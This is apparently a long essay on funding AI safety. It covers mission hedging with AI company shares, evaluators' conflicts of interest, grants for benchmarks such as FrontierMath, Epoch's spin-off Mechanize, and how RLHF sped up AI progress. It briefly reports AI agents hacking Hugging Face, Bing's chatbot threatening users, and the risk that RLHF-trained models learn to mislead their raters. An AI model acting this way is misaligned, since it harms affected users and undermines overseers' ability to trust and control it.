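Suppose a donor has $100 million to invest now and spend on AI safety in a few years. Shares in an AI company will triple if AI moves fast and halve if it does not. A steady fund will grow by 50 per cent in either case. The donor thinks fast progress has a 40 per cent chance. Both choices then produce $150 million on average, so the decision depends on whether a dollar of safety work does more if AI moves fast or if it does not.

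The table compares the choices under four assumptions. The last four columns give the average good done, expressed as the millions of dollars that would do the same good if spent in the slow case.

| Holding | Money if fast | Money if slow | A dollar does equal good in both cases | Twice as much if fast | Half as much if fast | Twice as much if fast, but only $200m is usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
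| All AI shares | $300m | $50m | 150 | 270 | 90 | 190 |
| Half and half | $225m | $100m | 150 | 240 | 105 | 220 |
| All steady fund | $150m | $150m | 150 | 210 | 120 | 210 |

If a dollar does twice as much when AI moves fast, the AI shares score 270 (0.4 × 300 × 2 for the fast case plus 0.6 × 50 for the slow one) and the steady fund scores 210. A donor might expect a dollar to do more in the fast case if safety research becomes more useful as dangerous systems get closer. But it might do less, because research has less time to pay off and new organisations have less time to hire. If a dollar does half as much in the fast case, the steady fund scores 120 and the AI shares score 90.

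The last column may be the most realistic for a large funder. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient's grantmakers routinely find that a shortage of staff, rather than of money, limits how much they give. If the donor cannot find good uses for more than $200 million, the extra $100 million from the AI shares is wasted, and a mixture of the two investments does best.

The case for holding AI shares also depends on what other donors hold. If AI advances quickly and AI shares rise, Anthropic's founders, its staff and the OpenAI Foundation will all have more to give at the same time. A small donor who also holds AI shares will then have extra money when the field already has plenty. That donor might do more good with investments that hold their value when AI shares crash, since safety groups could then lose several funders at once. Mission hedging recommends nearly the opposite for a donor acting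 alone.

The hedge also works only if share prices rise as AI becomes more dangerous. Hillebrandt says the investment should be in organisations that cause the harm, not ones whose prices merely move with it. A frontier AI company meets that condition, but its price also depends on interest rates, competitors and investors' moods. Anthropic lost roughly 40 per cent of its market value in the nine days after its shares began trading, though the danger from AI probably did not fall by a similar amount. Over the whole of 2026, its valuation rose as the technology advanced, so the hedge is imprecise but still has some use. It would fail badly if an accident or a lawsuit ruined the company when safety work was most urgent.

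If the most important years for safety research come before the shares are sold, $100 million spent now may do more than $300 million spent later.

### Whether the investor finances the company

Mission hedging can fund the activity that the donor wants to prevent, depending on who sells the shares. Anthropic issued new shares to Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn in 2021, so it received the money they invested. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on the stock market today pays another shareholder.

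There is little evidence that a single foundation's trades with other shareholders affect a company's finances, according to an American Economic Association interview with Roth Tran (2019). *Impact investing report* (Hillebrandt and Halstead, 2018) attributes this to investors who care only about returns. If ethical investors sell and the price drops, these investors will buy until it recovers. A funder should therefore expect to have very little effect on how fast Anthropic moves, whether it sells its shares for moral reasons or keeps them. There is some effect, since Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and may issue more of them, but one holder's decision is unlikely to matter much in a company worth around $1 trillion.

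This argument is a good defence of keeping shares but not of buying them from a start-up, because a donor who wanted a hedge in 2021 could have bought Alphabet shares on the stock market without giving any AI developer new capital. That hedge would have been weaker, since most of Alphabet's profit came from advertising, but it would have avoided most of the risk of speeding up AI. The early investors in Anthropic need some other justification, such as influence over the company or the quality of its safety work.

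### Budgets that follow share prices

In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not behave as intended. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood was one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Berger told Semafor that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy.

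Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That claim is too strong for Redwood's grant, because most of Coefficient's money has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. It could become true if Anthropic's founders and staff overtake him as the main donors to safety work.

The value of the pledges already varies widely with the share price. The founders' 80 per cent was worth about $131 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, but would be worth about $75 billion at a market value of $1 trillion. The difference is more than 50 times Coefficient's planned safety budget for 2026. Nobody had promised all of that money to safety, but a group that planned its hiring around the higher figure would have had to revise its plans within days.

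Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. They learned this when FTX collapsed and charities lost grants they had been counting on. FTX's own stake in Anthropic later sold for $884 million, according to Fortune (2025), and the proceeds went towards repaying its customers. A fall in Anthropic's shares would do less damage than FTX's collapse did, because charities would not have to return donations from employees who had earned their shares honestly. But having many donors gives little protection if they all hold shares in the same company. Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2025, according to Tuna in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre. That makes Coefficient less dependent on one couple, but it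 will reduce its dependence on AI valuations only if the new donors' money comes from elsewhere.

A committed mission hedger might reply that the budget is supposed to shrink when AI slows down. That makes sense for a donor choosing investments, but it is hard on the people who do the work. An evaluator that lays off half its researchers in a slow year cannot easily rehire them when progress speeds up, and a hedge is only useful if experienced people are there to spend the money.

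A fixed sale schedule helps with this. A funder could sell an eighth of its shares every three months for two years, whatever the price, and put the proceeds in ordinary investments. Safety groups could then plan further ahead, and nobody could accuse the funder of delaying a critical report until it had sold its shares. The funder would miss some of the gain if the shares tripled, as in the half-and-half row of the table, but if they halved, it would have twice as much money as it would with an all-AI portfolio.

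### Whether paid evaluators can still criticise

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its responsible scaling policy to recommend that outside bodies review developers' safety claims. The policy requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the revision, noted that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. If a nonprofit's donors own a lot of Anthropic shares, it can have good reason to hope that the price rises, even if it owns none itself.

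Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. An evaluator may soften a finding to please its donors, or donors may prefer evaluators who already agree with them, which makes censorship unnecessary. Transformer expects Anthropic's staff to give little to groups that want AI development to stop, and more to groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible.

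An honest evaluator can also lose readers' trust if its donors have ties to Anthropic. Readers may attribute its praise of Anthropic to those donors, and OpenAI can cite the same ties to dismiss its criticism. Berger insists that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and he is right that Coefficient does not have the same personal stakes as the two companies' leaders. But Karnofsky, who used to run it, is married to Anthropic's president, and Semafor describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, so some readers will not believe Berger whatever his staff do.

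The OpenAI Foundation is even more closely tied to the company it might pay others to examine, because it owns a quarter of OpenAI and appoints the company's board. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition that monitors OpenAI, asked whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares rather than cash it could spend on grants, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

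Safety groups handle this problem differently. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It has also turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, accepts money from large AI developers. When Transformer looked into this in early 2026, the Center for AI Safety and Yudkowsky's institute had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees. METR's rule is the most convincing, but it excludes many of the people most likely to want to fund such work.

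Recusal means that a grantmaker with a personal stake takes no part in a decision. It costs little and works well when one programme officer owns shares in the AI company or is married to someone who works there. It can't resolve the conflict of interest when the funder's whole budget depends on the company's share price, because everyone who could make the decision has a stake in it.

There is some evidence that funded groups speak up. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, yet Transformer printed an accusation by Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, that Coefficient refuses to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore's claim is unproven, and a funder can have many reasons to turn down a protest group, but an outlet afraid of Coefficient would have left the accusation out. Yudkowsky's institute also took grants from Open Philanthropy and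 later called for a halt to frontier AI development, including Anthropic's.

These examples are encouraging, but they mostly concern money that came from Facebook. Evaluators have not yet had to depend on large donations from Anthropic's staff, and published criticism can't reveal how much other criticism people kept to themselves. Disclosure would at least let readers judge for themselves, though even a careful outlet can leave something out. Transformer had to update its article to add that Longview Philanthropy, one of the funders it discussed, had given money to its publisher. As long as the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's stake remains unnamed, readers cannot check whether Anthropic shares paid for a report on Anthropic.

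## Grants for measuring AI, from benchmarks to the start-up Mechanize

Outside evaluators such as METR need tests hard enough to show what a new AI model can do. Many of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for measuring and comparing models, and safety-motivated funders have paid universities and nonprofits to build them. But AI companies can use published benchmarks too, and critics suspect that some of these grants have done more to improve AI than to make it safer.

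### Why funders want better tests

Much of AI policy depends on knowing what a model can do. In an "if-then commitment", a developer promises to take a step such as pausing training if its model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy began as one. These commitments mean little if nobody can tell when a model has reached the specified level, and Open Philanthropy gave this as a reason for a new round of grants in 2025.

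Open Philanthropy also hoped tests would settle some arguments about risk. People who doubt that AI could escape human control often doubt that it can manage long projects by itself, and a good benchmark would show whether it can. Governments can also learn from a rising score that AI is gaining a dangerous skill, such as hacking, while they still have time to prepare.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for the 2025 round, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, using two benchmarks that Open Philanthropy had funded: Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for biology.

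One reader of the 2025 announcement called the companies' safety policies "safety-washing" and thought that no decision could be based on tests like Cybench. Its author replied that companies were not the main audience for the results, and that current tests give some evidence but need to be harder. This is reasonable, but it means that a benchmark has little benefit to offset any speed-up in AI unless governments act on the results.

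### How a benchmark could speed up AI

A team that wants to build a better accounting agent (an AI system that can do an accountant's work with little supervision) first has to decide what good accounting looks like and how to score it. A published benchmark saves that work, so the team can try many changes and keep the ones that raise the score. Companies also advertise their scores, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude 3 Opus, so a well-known benchmark can draw effort towards whatever it measures.

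Benchmarks can also supply material for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a grade, and training makes the behaviour behind good grades more likely. Developers call the setting an "environment", which might be a simulated office with email, spreadsheets and a program that checks the finished work. Welcome to the Jungle's job-site profile *Software Engineer, Mechanize* describes the same process for programming tasks such as debugging and adding features. A benchmark for agents already has tasks, tools and a grader, so a developer can turn it into an environment fairly easily. Keeping the tasks secret prevents this, but a developer that knows roughly what they involve can write similar ones.

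The effect on investment is less direct. Investors often can't judge a model themselves, so rapid gains on a respected benchmark may persuade them that the next model is worth funding.

A higher score doesn't always mean a more capable model, though. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that AIs are "sometimes trained to the benchmark". They tested models on work that staff at their research group, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The two best models averaged 65 per cent, even though AI now beats people on a growing list of standard benchmarks. If developers chase a score in ways that don't help with real work, they waste effort and might even slow their own progress.

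### Grants to professors who build agents

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that test agents on important real-world tasks. The benchmarks did not have to focus on dangerous skills. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for Graham Neubig's research on web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do at work. Princeton received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan.

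A critic pointed out online that both professors were also building agents. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main project was OpenDevin, an open-source agent that develops software. Narasimhan said in his profile that his goal was to build intelligent agents that learn from experience and text. On this view, Open Philanthropy was paying for better agents as well as better tests.

Open Philanthropy had expected the objection. Max Nadeau, who presented the call in a webinar, said researchers would have to put some work into a capable agent to show accurately what existing models can do. He expected most of the effort to go into measuring performance rather than raising it.

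Nadeau's answer is reasonable but incomplete. A test that understates a model's abilities gives false reassurance, and professional agent builders often know best how to get the most out of a model. But the share of effort spent on an agent is a poor guide to the harm, because an agent that took a tenth of the budget could still be useful to thousands of programmers once its code was public.

One commenter thought the grants looked normal in size for academic research but were probably well above the salaries of the people doing the key work. At the time, Epoch was offering about $100,000 for a six-month contract to lead a maths benchmark. A professor with grant money left over could spend it on other projects, including agents.

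Even so, the grants probably did little to advance agents directly, since many well-funded companies were already building them by 2024. The benchmarks may have mattered more. In December 2024 Neubig and colleagues published TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm where AI agents browse the web, write code and message their co-workers. The best agent finished 24 per cent of the tasks. The benchmark helps forecast how soon AI might replace office workers, but it also closely resembles the environments that companies now build to train agents to replace them.

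### The 2025 call for evaluations

In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million, this time for benchmarks tied to catastrophe. It was most interested in tests of hacking, AI research, quick mastery of hostile new environments, and skills that help an AI undermine human oversight. It wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts, preferably for days.

Open Philanthropy said very little in the call about the risk of speeding up AI. The closest it came was to list, among projects it would consider funding, guidance for evaluators on "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets" when they publish results. It was therefore aware of the problem, but its published criteria did not require applicants to explain how developers might use their benchmark. Staff may still have asked about this when they assessed each proposal.

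Some of the criteria reduce the risk anyway. Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangerous skills to tests of general skills, so it would favor a hacking benchmark over a coding benchmark, which is more useful commercially. It also wanted researchers to keep some tasks private for the sake of accuracy, which also makes those tasks harder to train on.

Other criteria probably increase the risk. Open Philanthropy gave extra credit for fine-grained grading and for tasks that offer feedback along the way, for instance from automatic graders. These features help an evaluator tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. They also help a developer train a model, which learns very little from a task it always fails without earning partial credit.

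Benchmarks of AI research ability are the hardest case. Open Philanthropy wanted to measure this ability because a system that has it could speed up progress in everything else, possibly faster than society can adapt. It noted that developers already have strong commercial reasons to improve it. A benchmark would therefore add little to their motivation, but it could still save them from having to design a good test. The call also covered research on how much a finished model improves with better prompts, tools and further training, and how much improvement each extra dollar spent on these brings. Evaluators need such results to judge how capable a released model might become, and developers could use them to decide where to spend.

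### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu and others founded in 2022, studies how fast AI is improving and why. Its *Funders*, a list of donations of $70,000 or more, shows $13.3 million from Open Philanthropy before April 2025, about 90 per cent of the listed total up to then. Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025.

| Year | From Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving) | What happened |
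|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.0m | Epoch's first year |
| 2023 | $7.1m | Epoch raises money to last until September 2025 |
| 2024 | $4.1m | Epoch releases FrontierMath |
| 2025 | $8.6m | Epoch researchers launch Mechanize |
| 2026 | $26.1m | Google hires a Mechanize co-founder and some of its engineers |

In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of unpublished maths problems that range from doctoral level to open research questions. Leading models scored less than 2 per cent. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark, but Epoch did not acknowledge the company's support until December, around the time OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25 per cent. The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, after someone complained in an online post that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding.

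Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said the contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch was holding back. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the material.

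The secrecy was a serious mistake, even if OpenAI kept its promise. A mathematician who worried about AI might have refused to help a frontier AI company measure its models, and Epoch took away that choice. Epoch now says it will disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry.

Open Philanthropy's responsibility is harder to judge. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Open Philanthropy's only listed grant for the benchmark itself is $70,000 for improvements in March 2025. But Open Philanthropy had provided most of Epoch's funding before OpenAI hired it. Epoch says it charges clients at least what industry consultants would, so that it doesn't subsidise them by accident. If that was true of FrontierMath, donors' money did not lower OpenAI's bill, but it did help create a supplier that OpenAI could use.

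Epoch describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world. It accepts that many of its projects, such as FrontierMath, may help advance AI, but says it chooses them to improve public understanding. It also holds AI and chip shares, partly as mission hedging. A safety-motivated funder can sensibly pay for neutral research, just as a government worried about inflation pays for statistics that speculators also use. But the funder shouldn't assume that the research staff share its fears about AI.

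### The launch of Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that aims to enable "the full automation of the economy". Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two planned to stay for about another month. Mechanize called its potential market "absurdly large" because the world's workers earn around $60 trillion a year.

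The company builds simulated workplaces where AI agents practise computer work, starting with software development, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Mechanize says in a job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, that it sells them to "the leading AI labs". These are the companies whose progress most worries safety-motivated funders.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic thought the launch nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had contributed directly to frontier capabilities. *You Better Mechanize*, a blog post about the launch, describes Epoch as an AI safety organisation and the new company as a pivot. Others answered that Epoch had only ever tried to understand AI, and that anyone who felt betrayed had misunderstood it. Epoch shared the announcement and wished the founders well.

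There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy funded Mechanize. One online critic who had implied that it did agreed to correct the claim. The critic complained instead that Open Philanthropy's grants to Epoch probably helped pay Mechanize's founders while they studied the effects of automating jobs, and so may have supported the thinking behind the start-up. The critic also looked for signs that the founders had tried to automate jobs while at Epoch, but found only research on the economics.

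The complaint is stronger when it is about the founders' skills. They spent years at Epoch working on forecasts and difficult tests, largely at donors' expense, and then sold related expertise to AI companies. But nearly every employer trains people who later leave, and Barnett had already worked as a data scientist at the forecasting site Metaculus, so it would be unfair to hold Open Philanthropy responsible for the whole of their later careers.

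Another complaint is that by the time of the launch, Epoch may still have been spending donations from people who thought its leaders were more worried about AI than they now were. In February 2023 it was seeking funds to last until September 2025. One commenter asked whether an organisation in that position should offer to return unspent donations. But nobody has identified a promise that Epoch broke, and the same commenter acknowledged that the donors had paid for reports and forecasts and had received them.

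Sevilla, who runs Epoch, replied to some of the critics. He wrote that he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this, though he changed his mind often. He also said that his staff held a range of views and that people who disagreed with him still relied on Epoch's work. He gave the example of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about losing control of AI.

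Sevilla's views differ greatly from those of most safety-motivated funders. He supports faster AI development, partly because the benefits might arrive in time to help his older relatives. He also wrote that he would not accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15 per cent to 1 per cent. His views do not make Epoch's data less accurate, but a funder who wants more time before advanced AI arrives might reasonably ask which projects he will choose as director.

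Coefficient seems to have been satisfied, since it gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026. This was its largest listed grant to the group, and more than all its grants to Epoch up to the month of Mechanize's launch combined. Coefficient has presumably concluded that Epoch's research is worth the risk of another start-up like Mechanize, or that the risk is small.

The founders of Mechanize reject the premise that faster AI is dangerous. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics accuse them of destroying the world but offer "no standard argument" to answer. Soon after the launch, Erdil and Besiroglu also said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that they expected AGI to take decades and did not believe in a sudden intelligence explosion, though they did expect automation to make the economy grow extremely fast. If they are right, Mechanize brings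 forward a great deal of wealth without shortening a dangerous final period before AGI. Their long timelines look harder to defend now that the best models can do about two-thirds of what Epoch asks of its own staff on a set of regular tasks.

Besiroglu's answer about jobs is weaker. He said wages would rise because people would become more valuable in roles that AI cannot perform, but a company that succeeded in automating all work would leave no such roles. He added that people also get income from rents, dividends and welfare, but these are little help to someone who owns nothing and lives in a country with a poor welfare system.

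### What Google wanted from Mechanize

One sceptic in 2025 doubted that Mechanize would noticeably speed up AI, since very ambitious start-ups usually fail. In August 2026 Google was discussing a deal of about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Google's coding agents had fallen behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier that year Mechanize had announced only $9.1 million in funding, less than Open Philanthropy had given Epoch before Mechanize launched.

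The deal was complete by 12 September, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a Business Insider report. Besiroglu had worked at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had followed him there. The rest of the company continues to operate under a new chief executive.

The $1.5 billion is the value of the whole arrangement, which could include licence fees, salaries and payments to founders and investors, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. Even so, it comes to about $43 million for each of the start-up's 35 people, far more than Google would offer for something it could easily get elsewhere.

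But Mechanize has many competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that Deeptune, which builds "training gyms" where AI agents learn the work of accountants and customer support staff, raised $43 million in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another such company, whose backers include the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. If Mechanize had never existed, AI companies would have bought environments from these firms or built their own. Losing one good supplier might have set Google back some months in coding, but the field as a whole by much less, because Google was behind its rivals.

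Epoch's donors are responsible for only part of that small effect. The three founders already believed that automation would be hugely valuable and might have started a similar company or joined an AI developer if they had never worked at Epoch.

### Whether measurement changes the pace

Mechanize's success shows that AI companies value environments and the people who can build them. It is weaker evidence about public benchmarks, which are free and help every competitor equally. OpenAI's decision to commission FrontierMath is more relevant because it suggests that a leading developer wanted a harder test than it had. But OpenAI may have wanted the test as much for publicity as for research, and it could have paid someone else to write one.

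Scores on FrontierMath then rose much faster than most people expected. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy pointed readers to a prediction market on whether an AI would score above 85 per cent before 2028. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted 32 per cent by the end of 2026. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), his review of past forecasts, reports that models reached 94 per cent by September.

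A rise like this could mean that the benchmark sped up progress in maths, or that forecasters were too cautious about AI in general. Todd's review supports the second explanation. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) also underestimated the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which a set of maths problems can hardly have raised.

The timing of the first big jump in scores is also evidence against FrontierMath having had a large effect. OpenAI announced o3's score of 25 per cent about six weeks after Epoch released the benchmark, which is too soon for the release to have changed much. OpenAI had seen problems from the benchmark earlier, and could have used them to choose between versions of a model without training on them. But it had already released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. That training method probably explains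 more of the jump than any benchmark does, and o3 also used far more computing power than the models that had scored below 2 per cent.

A funder could test this with an experiment. It would commission benchmarks for, say, 20 similar occupations and publish ten of them, chosen at random. Evaluators would keep the other ten secret, along with a second version of each published benchmark that has different tasks of the same kind and difficulty. They would then run every new model on all of them.

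Suppose the average score started at 10 per cent on all three sets of tasks and after a year had risen to 40 per cent on the published tasks, 30 on their private twins, and 25 on the secret occupations. The 10-point gap between the published tasks and their twins would mostly reflect training to the test. The 5-point gap between the twins and the secret occupations would be a real gain in skill from publication. Models would have gained 20 points in the published occupations instead of 15, which is a third faster.

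Even that result would not prove that AI as a whole had sped up, because developers might have moved staff from the secret occupations to the published ones. Internal records could help settle this by showing whether a team hired more people or bought more computing power after a benchmark came out, or just changed what it worked on. Outsiders rarely see such records, but former employees could describe them, and a funder could ask an AI company for them before paying for the next benchmark the company wants.

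## Safety research and training that AI companies also use

AI companies can use the methods and benchmarks that safety funding produces, and hire the people it trains. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which a few researchers at OpenAI developed as a step towards controlling powerful AI. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant helped fund OpenAI when this work was starting, so money given for safety probably paid for a small part of the work.

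### How people's ratings train a model

At first, a language model has only learned to predict the next word in a large amount of text. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. To get it to answer, developers usually begin by training it to imitate good answers that people have written, a step they call supervised fine-tuning.

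In RLHF, the model then writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The scores are meant to predict what people would choose. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the choices people made.

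Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer also penalises the language model for departing too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it tends to produce strange answers that score well but nobody would like.

The method appealed to safety researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define in a formula. Its main weakness is that raters reward answers that look good to them, and a system much more capable than its raters might learn to mislead them.

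### From safety project to product

Paul Christiano, who led much of this work at OpenAI and later joined the board of its nonprofit, tells the history of the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. An early attempt with language models looked too weak to pursue. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which got the method working on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

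He never thought RLHF would be enough to control very powerful AI. He wanted to get it working so that researchers could study how it fails and build something better, such as a debate between AI systems with a human judge. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked.

In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which came out that November, combined RLHF with a stronger underlying model.

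### Christiano's estimate and its critics

In a footnote he added later, Christiano "would wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. He thought it had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

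Christiano thought the effect was small for several reasons. He believed that supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have produced a similar chatbot, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also thought other researchers would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important, and that a delay might have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up.

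A commenter on the essay thought the effect was much larger. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

Christiano at first found this unreasonable, but he accepted it as a share of all spending on AI in 2023. The commenter put that spending at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The commenter guessed eight to sixteen, because the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending. If at least half of the commenter's estimate was due to RLHF, then RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

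They mainly disagreed about whether a chatbot without RLHF would have been good enough. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained on highly rated answers and another trained with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. But the two versions may have differed in other ways, and average scores can miss the rare, embarrassing answers that matter most to a company. The commenter pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023 and had reportedly been trained without RLHF. Christiano replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, citing its constant repetition, which other models without RLHF did not show.

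They also disagreed about who else would have developed the method. The commenter argued that no laboratory focused on capabilities had done so before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. However, DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Irving helped build Sparrow, so it is weak evidence that the method would have spread without safety researchers.

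Another critic argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has real benefits and harms, which have to be weighed against each other. He is right, but both the benefits and the harms are smaller if others were likely to do the work anyway. The first commenter had heard safety researchers defend RLHF by saying that nobody else would do it.

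The benefit was also smaller than Christiano had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on medium-sized versions of GPT-3, but he now thinks they needed models about 100 times larger. He says the best argument against his work is that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited smaller models. He also thinks safety-minded people did more to speed up AI by helping to train large language models than by developing RLHF.

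Christiano's estimate that his work sped up AI by a few days is a reasonable guess for one person's share. For RLHF as a whole, a few weeks seems more likely, because companies need some way to stop public chatbots from embarrassing them. But any company that wanted to sell chatbots would have looked hard for such a method, so it is hard to believe that safety researchers sped up AI by many months.

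### Measuring a project's effect on capabilities

Researchers can try to measure capability spillover when they develop a safety method. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommends measuring how much the method improves both a safety score, such as how well a model notices unusual inputs, and general capabilities, such as accuracy in recognising ordinary images. A method that raises only the safety score clearly makes AI safer. If it raises both, the overall effect on safety is uncertain, because a more capable system can do more harm as well as more good.

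Hendrycks and Mazeika show that research can improve safety without advancing capabilities much. More accurate image-recognition models also tend to be better at noticing unusual images, but some methods improve that skill with almost no effect on accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to improve this "safety-capabilities ratio", and the most cautious researchers to avoid advancing capabilities at all.

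They single out training on human feedback as a safety method that also predictably makes models smarter, because users prefer smarter models. They also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study long-term problems, because many important problems can be studied in existing models and the rest of the field will improve capabilities anyway. Christiano agrees that others would have developed RLHF eventually, but he thinks it is hard to make progress on the deeper problems until somebody has put the basic solution into practice.

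Funders can't rely on the ratio alone, because it doesn't measure how large the safety gain is. A project that improves safety very slightly and capabilities not at all has an infinite ratio, so it would rank above a project that greatly improves safety but also improves capabilities a little.

Standard tests can miss commercial effects too. When OpenAI first used RLHF on GPT-3, the model's scores fell slightly on several public language tests. Someone relying only on the two recommended measurements might have concluded that RLHF had no spillover, although it made the model far easier to sell. Hendrycks and Mazeika identified the spillover by reasoning about what users want, and a funder would have had to do the same.

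### Safety tests that track capabilities

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues examined the tests themselves. The title refers to presenting better capabilities as progress on safety.

The team collected scores for 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models on 12 common tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. That combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models, and the team used it as each model's general capability score. They ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The resulting correlation can range from −100 per cent, when the rankings are exactly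 reversed, to 100 per cent, when they are identical.

The table gives some of the results for chat models. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other.

| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on long texts | 88.8% |
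| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
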